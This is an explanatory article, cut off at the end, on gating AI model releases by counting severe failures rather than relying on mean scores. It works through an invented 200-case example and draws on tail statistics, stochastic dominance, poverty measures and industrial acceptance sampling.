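# Tail-case regression testing for AI models: gating releases on the count of severe failures

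## What a release gate decides, with a worked example

Tail-case regression testing checks whether a new version of an AI model is fit to replace the current one. Developers run both versions on the same test inputs, score every output, and look at the worst outputs separately from the average. The "tail" is the low-scoring end of the distribution. An update can make most answers slightly better and a few much worse, which may raise both the average score and the number of severe failures.

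A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that uses test results to decide whether to release a new version or hold it back. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for a system of several cooperating language models that can also trigger a rollback to an earlier version. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), where a small model trains on problems it generates itself, a new version takes over only after passing four checks. One check requires a statistically significant improvement on the current version. Another limits forgetting by requiring that accuracy on the test suite of any earlier release drop by no more than 0.05. On a suite of 200 tasks, this allows a net loss of up to ten tasks, regardless of which tasks they are.

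### From software to models

Regression testing comes from software maintenance. A program has regressed when a change made to repair a fault or add a feature breaks something that used to work. The term is unrelated to the statistical method called regression. The textbook *Foundations of Software Testing* calls retesting after a repair "corrective" and retesting after an addition "progressive", and notes that a typical round includes both.

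The US National Bureau of Standards' survey *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (February 1981) defines regression testing as the retesting that must follow each modification. In each test, the tester picks an input, works out what the program should do with it, runs the program and compares the expected behaviour with the actual behaviour. The test succeeds if they agree and fails otherwise. The survey describes the expected behaviour as the hardest part to obtain. Ideally, it says, a tester would have an "oracle", a source that supplies the correct output for any input.

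The practice spread slowly, from a research topic in the early 1980s to industrial laboratories in the 1990s and software companies in this century (Hartmann, 2012). Some organizations now require it. NASA's *SWE-191*, a software engineering requirement, obliges project managers to run regression tests "to demonstrate that defects have not been introduced" into software already integrated or tested.

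A release gate for conventional software needs little design. A failed test indicates a fault, which blocks the release until someone fixes it.

This arrangement does not work for learned models. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) trained new copies of BERT, a language model then in wide use, changing only the random seed that sets the starting point. They counted negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new version got wrong. On four language tasks, between 2.3% and 4.2% of cases were negative flips, although accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Hardly any retrained model would be released if one negative flip were enough to block it.

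Ma, Yang and Kästner found the same in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), which studied large language models that customers use over the internet but do not control. They treated every pair among five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 as an update, and had each model label texts as toxic or non-toxic under four prompts. Across the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. When an update raised accuracy, it still made at least one previously correct prediction wrong 87.9% of the time.

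Five obsolete models from one company, tested on one kind of task, are narrow evidence. But *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in current systems that repair code. A new version can raise overall accuracy and still fail cases that the old one got right, so one failure proves little. Both teams also reject the average over the whole test set, because it is too coarse to show which behaviour has got worse. They propose testing "slices", groups of related cases, each with its own threshold. Counting severe failures is an alternative that keeps the whole test set together but ignores every case with a tolerable result.

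Model outputs also vary from run to run. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't guarantee identical outputs, according to *You've Changed* (2025). *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) claims that the same prompt never produces exactly the same answer twice, which is too strong for one-word answers but reasonable for long ones.

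Variation between runs can be larger than the difference a test is meant to detect. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), the measure of weak verification, one kind of failure, averaged 27.0 for the old version of a model and 31.0 for the new. The old version's three runs ranged from 20.7 to 32.8, so the higher average is not clear evidence of a regression. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs several attempts at each task for this reason, and calls each attempt a trial in its January 2026 guidance.

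A regression test for a language model cannot require the same text as last time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a frozen set of test cases that developers rerun whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change significantly. The developers look for a breach of some constraint, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal.

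Often an output doesn't clearly pass or fail. A summary may be accurate but clumsy, or fluent but contain an invented figure. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, therefore scores each output on a scale. Software testers in 1981 wanted an oracle to judge whether outputs were correct, and a grader does that job less reliably. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, which describes testing a tool that finds leaked passwords and keys in code, treats a model grader's verdict as another prediction that can be wrong.

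### The 200-case example

Suppose a developer has 200 test inputs and a grader that scores outputs from 0 to 10. A case is one test input and the score the grader gave the model's output on it. The baseline is the model version now in use, and the candidate is its proposed replacement. The developer also sets a finding threshold of 4 and records any case that scores below it as a severe failure. These numbers are invented, and real scores would be much less tidy.

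| Number of cases | Baseline score | Candidate score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 8.0 | 8.4 | slightly better |
| 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | no change |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | became severe failures |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | severe failures before, now worse |
| **Mean of all 200** | **7.66** | **7.85** | up by 0.19 |
| **Severe failures** | **4** | **14** | up by 10 |

The candidate gains 0.4 points on each of 180 cases, for a total of 72 points. It loses three points on each of ten cases and one point on each of four, for a total of 34. The net gain of 38 points over 200 cases raises the mean by 0.19.

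One possible gate releases the candidate if its mean score is at least as high as the baseline's. The candidate's mean is 7.85 and the baseline's is 7.66, so the developer releases the candidate. Another is a count gate, which limits the number of severe failures. In its relative form, it allows release only if the candidate has no more severe failures than the baseline. The candidate has 14 and the baseline has 4, so the developer holds the candidate back. The same scores lead to opposite decisions, depending on which measure the developer chose beforehand.

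A count gate can also set an absolute limit. With a limit of five severe failures, the baseline would pass and the candidate would fail. With a limit of 15, both would pass. With a limit of three, both would fail, and the developer would be running a version that does not meet the developer's own standard. A relative gate avoids that problem, but it treats the baseline's number of severe failures as acceptable, however high it is.

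The count doesn't show how bad each severe failure is or which cases failed. The four cases that dropped from 3.0 to 2.0 don't affect it because they were already below the threshold, though other tail statistics do reflect how far the worst cases fall. Here the candidate fixed none of the baseline's four severe failures and added ten, for a total of 14. A candidate that fixed all four and broke 14 others would have the same count, but would have hurt more of the people who relied on the old version. A developer can tell these situations apart only by keeping the score for each case, not just the two totals.

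GitHub used a similar gate. Its engineers wanted fewer false alarms from the leak-finding tool, but they would advance a new configuration only if recall, the share of real credentials that the tool catches, stayed within a range set beforehand. On a fixed set of real credentials, limiting the fall in recall is the same as limiting the number of extra misses. The engineers illustrate the rule with a hypothetical experiment that they would not advance because recall drops below the limit, even though precision improves greatly. They report that the configuration they finally chose removed 95% of the false positives in the test data and kept recall within the range, but they don't say how large a drop they would have accepted.

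After a candidate is held back, somebody still has to read the ten cases to find out what went wrong. GitHub's engineers sorted a sample of their errors by likely source and found that the possible sources included the prompt, the input, the surrounding software, the dataset and the labels, as well as the model. In the 200-case example, the grader might have wrongly marked ten good answers as failures. Holding the release gives the developer time to check before the candidate reaches users.

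### Hard, rare and costly cases

People discussing tail cases often confuse three separate properties: how hard a case is, how rarely similar cases occur in use, and how much harm a failure would cause. For example, a request for the local emergency number is easy for a model and not especially unusual, but a wrong answer could kill someone.

A hard-case set is a test set made of cases that models tend to fail. Developers who worry about severe failures want to test on such cases, but the set can miss new failures if it includes only cases the baseline failed. Suppose the developer in the example had kept only the four cases on which the baseline failed severely. The candidate also fails those four severely, so the counts would be equal and the relative count gate would let the candidate through. The set would miss all ten of the candidate's new failures, which are on cases the baseline handled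 passably.

There is some evidence that real regressions behave like this. Ma and colleagues estimated the models' confidence in their labels by running each text 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. Average confidence was lower for the cases that flipped than for those that did not, but in 63.8% of the regressions the model gave the same label every time. A test set made up only of texts whose labels varied between runs would have missed most of the regressions. A text can be hard even if its label never varies, since a model can be consistently wrong, but the result counts against looking for regressions only where a model's labels already vary.

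Rarity is how often an input comes up in use, and the make-up of a test set may not reflect it. Ma and colleagues used two datasets. One was a sample of 1,000 comments from an online platform, of which 41 were toxic. They built the other from 74 GitHub discussions known to be toxic and 100 that were not toxic. Toxic discussions thus made up 42.5% of the second set, and 90% of the regressions fell on them. Those regressions don't show how often an ordinary user would meet one. To estimate that, a developer needs to know how common such discussions are in real traffic. The mismatch can also run the other way. GitHub's engineers warn that edge cases seldom seen in benchmarks can be common sources of failure in production.

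How much a failure matters depends on its consequences. The National Bureau of Standards' survey compares a program that lands aircraft with one that matches people for car pools. The first calls for much more confidence because a malfunction does more harm. GitHub's engineers made a similar distinction within a single tool, where wrongly suppressing an alert about a real credential can matter more than showing a developer an unnecessary one.

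A score of 2.0 may stand for a flat joke or a wrong drug dose, so the score alone does not show how much harm a failure would do. "Severe failure" here means only a case that scores below the finding threshold. It coincides with serious harm only if the developer told the grader to reserve low scores for harmful outputs or chose cases where a bad output does harm. If the ten new failures in the example are flat jokes, a developer might reasonably release the candidate for the sake of the other 180 cases, but no improvement from 8.0 to 8.4 would make up for ten wrong drug doses.

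The count of severe failures is less reliable than the example makes it look. It is based on 14 cases out of 200, one run of each version, one grader, and a threshold that somebody chose. If the threshold were 5.5 instead of 4, each version would have 20 severe failures, and the relative count gate would release the candidate.

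## What the mean hides and what tail statistics show

In any update, small gains on many cases can outweigh large losses on a few, as they did in the 200-case example. Suppose a share p of the cases loses L points on average and the rest gain g points on average. The mean changes by (1 − p)g − pL, so it rises whenever (1 − p)g is greater than pL. In the example, 14 of the 200 cases lost 34 points in total, so p is 0.07 and L is about 2.43. The other 186 gained 72 points in total, so g is about 0.39. This makes (1 − p)g equal to 0.36 and pL equal to 0.17, so the mean rises by 0.19.

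The mean falls only if L exceeds g multiplied by (1 − p)/p. That multiplier is about 13 when 7% of cases get worse, and 99 when 1% do. If all 14 cases had dropped to zero, they would have lost 62 points in total, and the candidate's mean would still have beaten the baseline's, at 7.71. If one case in a hundred falls from 10 to 0, an average gain of just over 0.1 on the others keeps the mean from falling.

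*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) reports a real case of the mean hiding poor results, though in programs written by language models rather than in the models themselves. The programs were heuristics, short decision rules for jobs such as admitting batches of work to graphics processors. On that job, heuristics tuned for the best mean did worse than a plain first-come, first-served rule on 7.5% of input streams. Over the worst 5% of streams, they were 9.2% worse on average.

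A mean can also mislead in the opposite direction when the scale has no limit at the bad end. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) examines cross-entropy, a loss that grows without limit as a model assigns less probability to the word that comes next. A few words with very high losses can dominate the mean. One training change made the mean loss worse, but a model grader judged the resulting text to be better. The paper suggests using the median to measure typical behaviour and the 95th percentile to monitor the tail.

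Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme case in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*. They asked ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI coding model, for 20 scripts to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. Three scripts failed to run. Eight did about as well as the middling entries by human statisticians in a 2016 competition. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. The average error of the 17 working scripts is about 19 billion standard deviations, which does not describe the performance of any of them.

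A scale from 0 to 10 prevents such absurdities, because one case can move the mean of 200 cases by at most 0.05. But this also means that a disastrous answer hardly lowers the mean.

### How much a mean rules out

A high mean does limit the share of severe failures. Let M be the highest possible score, m the mean and t the finding threshold. Each severe failure falls short of M by more than M − t, and the average shortfall over all cases is M − m. The share of severe failures therefore can't exceed (M − m)/(M − t).

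For the candidate, the maximum share of severe failures is (10 − 7.85)/(10 − 4), or 35.8%, which allows up to 71 severe failures in 200 cases. The mean would be 7.85 if 71 cases scored 3.94 and 129 scored 10, but also if all 200 scored 7.85, with no severe failures. From the mean alone, a developer can tell only that the count is between 0 and 71.

The baseline's mean of 7.66 gives a ceiling of 39%. The candidate's higher mean lowered that ceiling by about three percentage points, but the actual share of severe failures rose from 2% to 7%. The mean would have to be at least 9.88 to guarantee a share of 2% or less. If the scale had no maximum, the mean would not set such a ceiling.

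### The tail statistics

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats the mean, the quantile and the tail average as weighted averages of the scores sorted from lowest to highest. The mean weights every position equally. A tail average gives equal weight to the worst scores, for example the lowest tenth, and none to the rest. A quantile puts all the weight on one position, and the minimum is the quantile at the lowest position. A count reverses the quantile calculation, because a developer fixes a score and counts the cases below it instead of fixing a share of cases and finding the score that marks it off.

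| Statistic | Definition | Baseline | Candidate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | number of cases below 4 | 4 | 14 | how far below 4 they are |
| Low quantile | 20th lowest of 200 scores (10th percentile) | 5.0 | 5.0 | how low the scores under that position go |
| Tail average | mean of the 20 lowest scores | 4.6 | 2.9 | whether many cases are bad or a few are terrible |
| Minimum | lowest score | 3.0 | 2.0 | how many cases are nearly as bad |
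| Tail index | how quickly cases thin out as they get worse | no usable estimate | no usable estimate | how many bad cases there are |

The 10th percentile does not change, because all ten new severe failures rank below it, but the 5th percentile falls from 5.0 to 2.0. A developer who tracks only one quantile will miss a regression that doesn't change the score at that quantile.

A tail average responds to any change among the lowest scores. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* compared heuristics tuned on a tail average with others tuned on the 95th percentile. In three case studies, those tuned on the tail average improved on the baseline by 46% to 62% more on the worst 5% of inputs. This measure is also a tail average, so it favours the heuristics tuned on one, but the size of the difference suggests that the two statistics are poor substitutes for each other.

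Different definitions of the tail average can give different results when many cases share a score. *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms in language models' answers, averages all risk values at or beyond the 95th percentile. For the baseline's worst 5%, that rule sets the cutoff at a score of 5.0 and averages all 20 cases at or below it, giving 4.6. The ten lowest scores alone average 4.2. Ties are rare among risk values with many decimals but common when graders give whole marks, so a written gate should state which rule it uses.

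With pass-or-fail scores, a tail average may add nothing to the mean. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that when less-than-perfect results are rarer than the chosen tail fraction, the tail contains all of them plus some perfect ones. Suppose 7% of cases score 0 and the rest score 1. The mean is 0.93 and the average of the worst tenth is 0.3. Each fall of 0.01 in the mean lowers the tail average by 0.1, so you can calculate either number from the other.

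A tail average also measures how severe failures are only as far as the grader's scale allows. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored text with Detoxify, a program that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. Detoxify gave a fictional murder threat, a sports fan's rant and a quoted argument between passengers almost the same score (0.995 to 0.998), so no statistic calculated from those scores can separate the three.

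Zhou's main subject is the tail index, a number that describes the shape of the tail separately from its size. It is zero if ever-worse cases become rare exponentially fast, positive if they become rare more slowly, and negative if there is a hard limit to how bad a case can be. Two models could have the same mean and tail average and still differ in how likely a truly extreme failure is. The index would be useful for detecting this difference, but estimates of it are very unstable. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, only 100 scores lay beyond Zhou's threshold, and adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. In this one toxicity test, the index added no information beyond the mean and tail average. A tail index is therefore unsuitable for a gate with 200 cases.

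### Changes case by case

Like the count, the other tail statistics don't show which cases got worse. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* instead subtracts the baseline's result from the candidate's on each input and averages the worst differences. In the 200-case example, the candidate's worst 20 changes average −1.7. The imagined candidate fixed all four of the baseline's severe failures and broke 14 other cases. If it has the same list of scores as the example's candidate, and those 14 cases scored 8.0 under the baseline, the worst-tenth average is 2.9 for both candidates, but the imagined one's worst 20 changes average −4.2.

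The paper proves that if the average of the worst changes is an improvement over the whole population of inputs, then the tail average of the results and the mean both improve. Requiring such an improvement before releasing a language model would be far too strict. With right-or-wrong scoring, unchanged cases count as zero, so a single negative flip usually makes the average of the worst changes negative. The retrained copies of BERT that Xie and colleagues tested would all have failed. A developer could still use this average with a looser limit, such as an average loss of no more than half a point.

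### Comparing versions at every threshold

The verdict of the relative count gate may depend on the choice of threshold. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5.5 reverses the verdict, and so does raising it to 6, where each version has 20 cases below the threshold. At 2.5, as at 4, the developer holds the candidate back, because the candidate has 14 severe failures and the baseline has none.

One way around this is to compare the counts at every threshold. A version has first-order stochastic dominance over another if it never has more cases below a threshold and has fewer below at least one. According to *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), anyone who prefers higher scores and maximizes expected utility will prefer the dominant version, however much they value each step on the scale. This settles most disagreements about values, but dominance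 is hard to achieve. In the example, all 200 of the baseline's scores are below 8.2, compared with 20 of the candidate's. The candidate is better at the top of the scale but worse at the bottom, so neither version dominates.

Economists who study poverty face the same problem in choosing a poverty line. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, describes comparing two populations at every line from zero, but only up to some highest plausible value. If one population has no more poverty at any line in that range, and less at some, the ranking doesn't depend on the exact line. For thresholds from 0 to 8, the candidate never has fewer cases below the threshold than the baseline, and it has more for thresholds above 2 and up to 5. A threshold of 6 would miss the difference, but no reasonable threshold for a severe failure favours the candidate. This is a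 stronger reason to hold the candidate back than any argument for setting the threshold at 4.

Second-order stochastic dominance is a weaker requirement. One version dominates another in this sense if its tail average is at least as high for every fraction of cases, from the single worst case to the whole set. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, prove that this is equivalent to having no greater average shortfall below any fixed target. Everyone who likes higher scores and dislikes risk prefers the dominant version. That version can't have a lower mean, because the tail average over the whole set is the mean.

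The example fails this test too. The baseline has the higher tail average for the worst 20, 50 and 100 cases. The two are level at 105 cases, and the candidate is ahead beyond that. So a developer would prefer the baseline when averaging the worst half of the cases, but the candidate when averaging all of them.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński also show that a single quantile can contradict second-order dominance. Suppose one version scores 5.95 on all 200 cases, while another scores 6.0 on 198 cases and 0 on two. The first version has the higher tail average for every fraction, including the whole set. But its 10th percentile is lower, at 5.95 against 6.0, so gating on that quantile would select the version with two zeros.

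### The case for the mean

Where neither version dominates, someone has to decide how to trade gains against losses, and there is a serious argument for using the mean. Expected utility theory holds that a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions ranks uncertain prospects by their average utility. A terrible outcome gets a very low utility, so the average already accounts for how much the person dislikes it. If each score measured an answer's value to the person who receives it, and the test cases resembled actual use, the mean would estimate the average value of an answer. A developer who held back the candidate would then give up an average of 0.19 points per request, or 190,000 points over a million requests. By this argument, anyone who still objected to the ten falls from 5.0 to 2.0 would be claiming that those answers deserved less than 2.0.

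The usual reply, that benchmark scores aren't utilities, is right. A grader who follows a rubric can rank outputs, but averaging the scores requires much more than a ranking. For instance, the average treats 15 improvements from 8.0 to 8.4 as exactly offsetting two falls from 5.0 to 2.0, and nobody designing a 0–10 rubric establishes that they do.

The reply is weaker than its supporters might like, because a tail average adds up the same doubtful numbers as the mean. For a count, the grader only needs to put each output on the correct side of the threshold. But treating all outputs on the same side as equally good or equally bad also involves a crude value judgement.

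The count of severe failures, divided by the number of cases, is also a mean. If each case has a loss of 1 when it scores below the threshold and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the share of severe failures, which is 0.02 for the baseline and 0.07 for the candidate. This loss drops from 1 to 0 at the threshold, while the loss implied by the ordinary mean falls in a straight line as the score rises. The two sides of the dispute therefore disagree about which loss function to average. Information about how much harm failures cause can settle that disagreement, but further statistical argument can't.

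Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, considers an investor who cares about average wealth and the chance of ending up below some survival level. If the investor accepts the axioms of expected utility, the only consistent way to combine the two is to subtract a fixed penalty times that chance from average wealth. The corresponding utility is a straight line with a sudden drop at the survival level.

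In the example, the candidate is ahead by 38 points in total but has ten more severe failures. The two versions are equal if each severe failure carries a penalty of 3.8 points on top of the score already lost. If the penalty should be higher, the developer should keep the baseline. A flat joke probably deserves a smaller penalty than that, and a wrong drug dose a far larger one. The calculation doesn't determine the right penalty, but it is much easier to argue about the penalty for a failure than about the merits of two statistics.

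Arzac is more critical of fixed limits. An investor who refuses any portfolio with more than a 5% chance of ruin won't accept 5.1% for any gain in average wealth, and Arzac notes that no utility function can represent this preference. An absolute count gate works the same way. With a limit of five severe failures, a developer must hold back a candidate with six and a mean of 9.5, however the current version performs. Arzac advises working out the best portfolio for every possible limit and then choosing among them.

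That advice suits an investor choosing for himself. A release team has a stake in the result, and if it sets the penalty for a failure after seeing the scores, it can usually find one that lets its candidate pass. Fixing a limit on failures in advance prevents this but leads to some bad decisions near the limit. Fixing the penalty in advance would also prevent it, and would let a large enough gain outweigh one more failure.

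### Depth and the cliff at the threshold

Counting severe failures also has defects, which poverty researchers worked through decades ago. The poverty rate, or headcount ratio, is the share of people whose income falls below a line, so it is the same statistic as the share of severe failures. The USDA Economic Research Service notes that a policy could make the poor even poorer without changing the headcount. In *Poverty*, Sen (1976) set out to replace the measures then in use with one derived from axioms.

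*The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 2010) explains two of those axioms. A poverty measure should rise when a poor person's income falls and when a poor person gives money to a less poor one. The headcount fails both tests. It fails the first in the example, where four cases dropped from 3.0 to 2.0 without raising the count.

Foster and colleagues' own family of measures repairs the fault with a small change. For each person below the line, take the shortfall as a fraction of the line and raise it to a chosen power. Everyone else counts as zero, and the measure is the average over the whole population. With a power of 0, the result is the headcount. Applied to the example with a line of 4, the family gives these values:

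| Power | Name | Baseline | Candidate | Candidate ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | headcount | 0.02 | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| 1 | poverty gap | 0.005 | 0.035 | 7 |
| 2 | squared gap | 0.00125 | 0.0175 | 14 |

Higher powers give more weight to the deepest shortfalls, until only the worst case matters. The five worst scripts that Perrett and colleagues collected had typical errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations. With a finding threshold of 3 standard deviations, each counts as one severe failure, however large its error.

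Ignoring depth also gives developers an incentive to fix the mildest severe failures first. In the World Bank handbook's example, an official has lifted two people, with incomes of $1,000 and $800, over the poverty line and has $600 left. That isn't enough to bring either of the two poorest people up to the line, so an official judged on the headcount has no reason to spend it. Similarly, a developer who needs two fewer severe failures to pass a gate will fix cases that score 3.9 before those that score 0.5.

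The count also depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. A drop from 4.1 to 3.9 adds one severe failure, but a drop from 9.0 to 4.1 adds none. If two cases score 3.5, and one falls to 0 while the other rises to 4.0, the count goes from two to one. The invented example avoids this problem because no score lies within a point of the threshold, but real scores do cluster there, and they vary from run to run.

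The gap measures make the change at the threshold less abrupt and reflect how far scores fall below it, but they treat differences between scores as amounts, which critics of the mean object to. If the grader's scale deserves little trust, the count is the safer choice for the gate. The poverty gap takes no extra work to calculate, and reporting it beside the count would reveal a candidate whose severe failures had become much worse.

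### Averages by subgroup

Many developers look for hidden damage by splitting the test set into groups, such as topics or languages, and averaging each one. Suppose the 200 cases are split evenly across ten topics, 20 to a topic. If all ten new severe failures fall in one topic and that topic's other ten cases each gain 0.4, its average falls by 1.3 points, which is an obvious drop.

Suppose each topic contains 18 of the improved cases, one of the new severe failures, and one other case, which is either one of the six that stayed at 5.0 or one of the four that fell from 3.0 to 2.0. In each topic, the gains total 7.2 points and the losses total 3 or 4, so the average rises by 0.21 in six topics and by 0.16 in the other four. The masking condition holds within each topic just as it does for the whole set, so subgroup averages reveal severe failures only if the failures cluster in a labeled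 group.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) reduces the dependence on labels. Its method estimates a model's performance on the worst subpopulation of a given size that a chosen set of attributes, such as age or income, can define. It covers combinations of attributes and continuous attributes, so nobody has to list the groups beforehand. But the method can't separate two requests that match on every chosen attribute, so if the model fails only one, their results are averaged together.

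Developers can calculate a worst-tenth average without knowing any attributes of the cases. It is the mean over the worst-scoring tenth, so no other group of that size can have a worse mean. But those cases may have nothing in common that would help the developer find the cause.

Counts of severe failures can be broken down by label. Foster and colleagues recall that Sudhir Anand used Sen's measure in a 1977 study of poverty in Malaysia but had to go back to the headcount to compare groups, because Sen's measure doesn't break down by subgroup. The headcount does, and so does every other measure in the family Foster and colleagues proposed. In the evenly spread example, the 14 severe failures are spread over ten topics, with one or two in each. Those counts are too small to show that one topic is worse than another, but the developer can use them to find the cases to read. Those cases may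 share a feature that no label recorded, such as a table in the input or an unusual date format, and the developer can add a label for it before the next release.

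## How many cases a count needs: false alarms and missed regressions

The counts in the 200-case example, 4 severe failures for the baseline and 14 for the candidate, depend partly on chance. Another 200 inputs would probably give different counts, and so might another run on the same inputs. A gate based on such counts can therefore hold back a candidate that is no worse than the baseline (a false alarm) or pass one that is worse (a miss). Industrial inspectors worked out how to calculate the probability of both errors about a century ago.

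### Acceptance sampling

A factory that makes lamps by the thousand can test a sample from each batch instead of every lamp. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to design tests that would stop bad batches, or "lots", with as little inspection as possible. An inspector tests n randomly chosen pieces and accepts the lot if at most c of them are defective. An absolute count gate applies the same rule, with test cases as the pieces and severe failures as the defects. Bank supervisors apply a similar rule to days of unexpectedly large trading losses.

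*What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, says the US military first used acceptance sampling to test bullets in the Second World War, when testing every bullet would have left none to ship. That date seems too late, because Dodge and Romig's *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) describes procedures already in wide use for telephone equipment in the Bell System, based on ideas from 1924 and 1927. Both sources stress that the test is for deciding what to do with a batch rather than estimating its quality. Likewise, a candidate model that passes by having no more than four severe failures in 200 cases may still have a true severe-failure rate above 2%.

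Dodge and Romig start from the worst quality that a buyer can tolerate. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch of that quality, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting product of the usual quality. In one of their examples, a batch has 1,000 pieces, the buyer can tolerate 3% defective, and the product is usually 0.45% defective. An inspector who tests 75 pieces and allows no defects will accept a 3% defective batch one time in ten, as will one who tests 170 pieces and allows two defects. But the first inspector rejects product of the usual quality 28.7% of the time, and the second only 4.2%. Allowing no defects in the smaller sample therefore gives no extra protection against a 3% defective batch and raises nearly seven times as many false alarms.

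The comparison with language models is imperfect because Dodge and Romig assume a random sample and an inspector who never overlooks a defect, whereas developers often pick test cases by hand and graders make mistakes. When a lot fails, the inspector also checks every remaining piece and replaces the bad ones, which a developer can't do with answers the model hasn't given yet.

### The operating characteristic curve

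For any choice of n and c, the operating characteristic curve shows the chance of passing at each true failure rate. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the aim as a high chance of passing at failure rates up to the one buyer and supplier have agreed on, and a low chance above it. A perfect test's curve would drop vertically at the agreed rate, but real curves slope down, more steeply as n grows.

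The usual calculation uses the binomial model. It treats the n cases as independent random draws from a large population in which a share p would fail severely. The chance of exactly k failures is then C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. Adding this up for every k from 0 to c gives the chance of passing. With 200 cases, the results are:

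| True rate of severe failures | Passes with c = 0 | Passes with c = 4 | Passes with c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 63% | 98% |
| 3% | 0.2% | 28% | 85% |
| 4% | 0.03% | 9.5% | 59% |
| 5% | under 0.01% | 2.6% | 33% |
| 7% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

Suppose the baseline's true rate of severe failures is 2%, so it averages four in a test of 200 cases. A limit that allows up to four failures will hold back an equally good candidate 37% of the time and pass a candidate with twice the baseline's rate 9.5% of the time. Raising the limit to eight cuts false alarms to 2%, but the candidate with the doubled rate then passes 59% of the time. A limit of six gives 11% false alarms and 31% misses. No limit makes both errors rare with only 200 cases. With 600 cases and a limit of 17, the false alarm rate is 6% and the miss rate is 8%.

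With a relative gate, the baseline's count also varies by chance. If the baseline fails severely on 4 of 200 random cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 0.5% to 5%. If the candidate and baseline both have a true rate of 2% and are tested on separate random samples of 200 cases, the candidate will have more severe failures than the baseline 43% of the time.

Dodge and Romig's double sampling can reduce testing by requiring a second sample only when the first gives a doubtful result. The inspector sets two limits on the number of defects. The lot passes if the first sample has no more defects than the lower limit, and fails if it has more than the upper limit. Otherwise, the inspector takes a second sample and compares the combined number of defects with the upper limit. A developer could reserve some test cases for the second sample.

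The inspector chooses both limits before starting, so the risks of the whole procedure are known. But retesting a failed candidate until it passes raises the chance of releasing a bad one. With a limit of four severe failures, a candidate that fails severely on 4% of cases has a 9.5% chance of passing one test on 200 new cases. If the team allows it three such attempts and releases it after any pass, the chance is 26%.

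### Fixed cases and repeated runs

The binomial figures assume 200 new cases in each run, but developers usually rerun a fixed set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of a test result into two parts, one from the choice of questions and the other from the randomness of the answers. On a fixed set, only the randomness of the answers makes the result change from run to run.

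If case i fails severely with probability q_i and the outputs are independent, the variance of the count on a fixed set is the sum of q_i(1 − q_i) over all cases. The binomial model, in which each of 200 cases has a 2% chance of failing, gives an average count of four and a variance of 200 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92, or a standard deviation of about two failures. Any other mix of probabilities with the same average gives a smaller variance. If four cases always fail and the others never do, the count is four every time. If eight cases each fail half the time and the others never do, the standard deviation is 1.4.

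This helps little when the limit equals the average count. With the eight uncertain cases, an unchanged model exceeds a limit of four in 36% of runs, almost as often as under the binomial model, but it can never exceed a limit of eight. A developer can measure the false alarm rate directly by running the baseline many times on the fixed set and counting how often it fails the gate.

Even a stable count describes only those 200 cases. To estimate how often users will encounter a severe failure, the developer still has to account for chance in which cases were included, and rerunning the same cases doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

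Repeated runs reduce the part of the variance that comes from random outputs. In one of Miller's examples, each answer is right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. In another of Miller's examples, a 198-question test compares two models. The smallest difference it detects 80% of the time falls from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5 when each model answers every question ten times instead of once.

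A developer using a count gate also has to decide how to combine repeated runs of a case into one result. Suppose a case fails severely in 10% of runs and the developer runs it five times. The case has a 41% chance of adding to the total if any failure counts, but only a 0.9% chance if a majority of the runs must fail. If the developer instead adds up the share of failed runs, the case contributes 0.1 on average, which matches how often a user would see that failure. A limit suited to one method will be badly wrong for another. Both model versions also need the same number of runs.

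Lowering the temperature to make outputs more repeatable is a poor substitute. Miller advises against it unless the developer wants to study the model at the lower setting. In a true-or-false version of the example above, setting the temperature to zero makes the model always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest. This removes the randomness in the answers but triples the variance due to the choice of questions. A case that fails one time in ten at the normal temperature might never fail at zero, so the test would miss a failure that users will see.

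### Testing changes case by case

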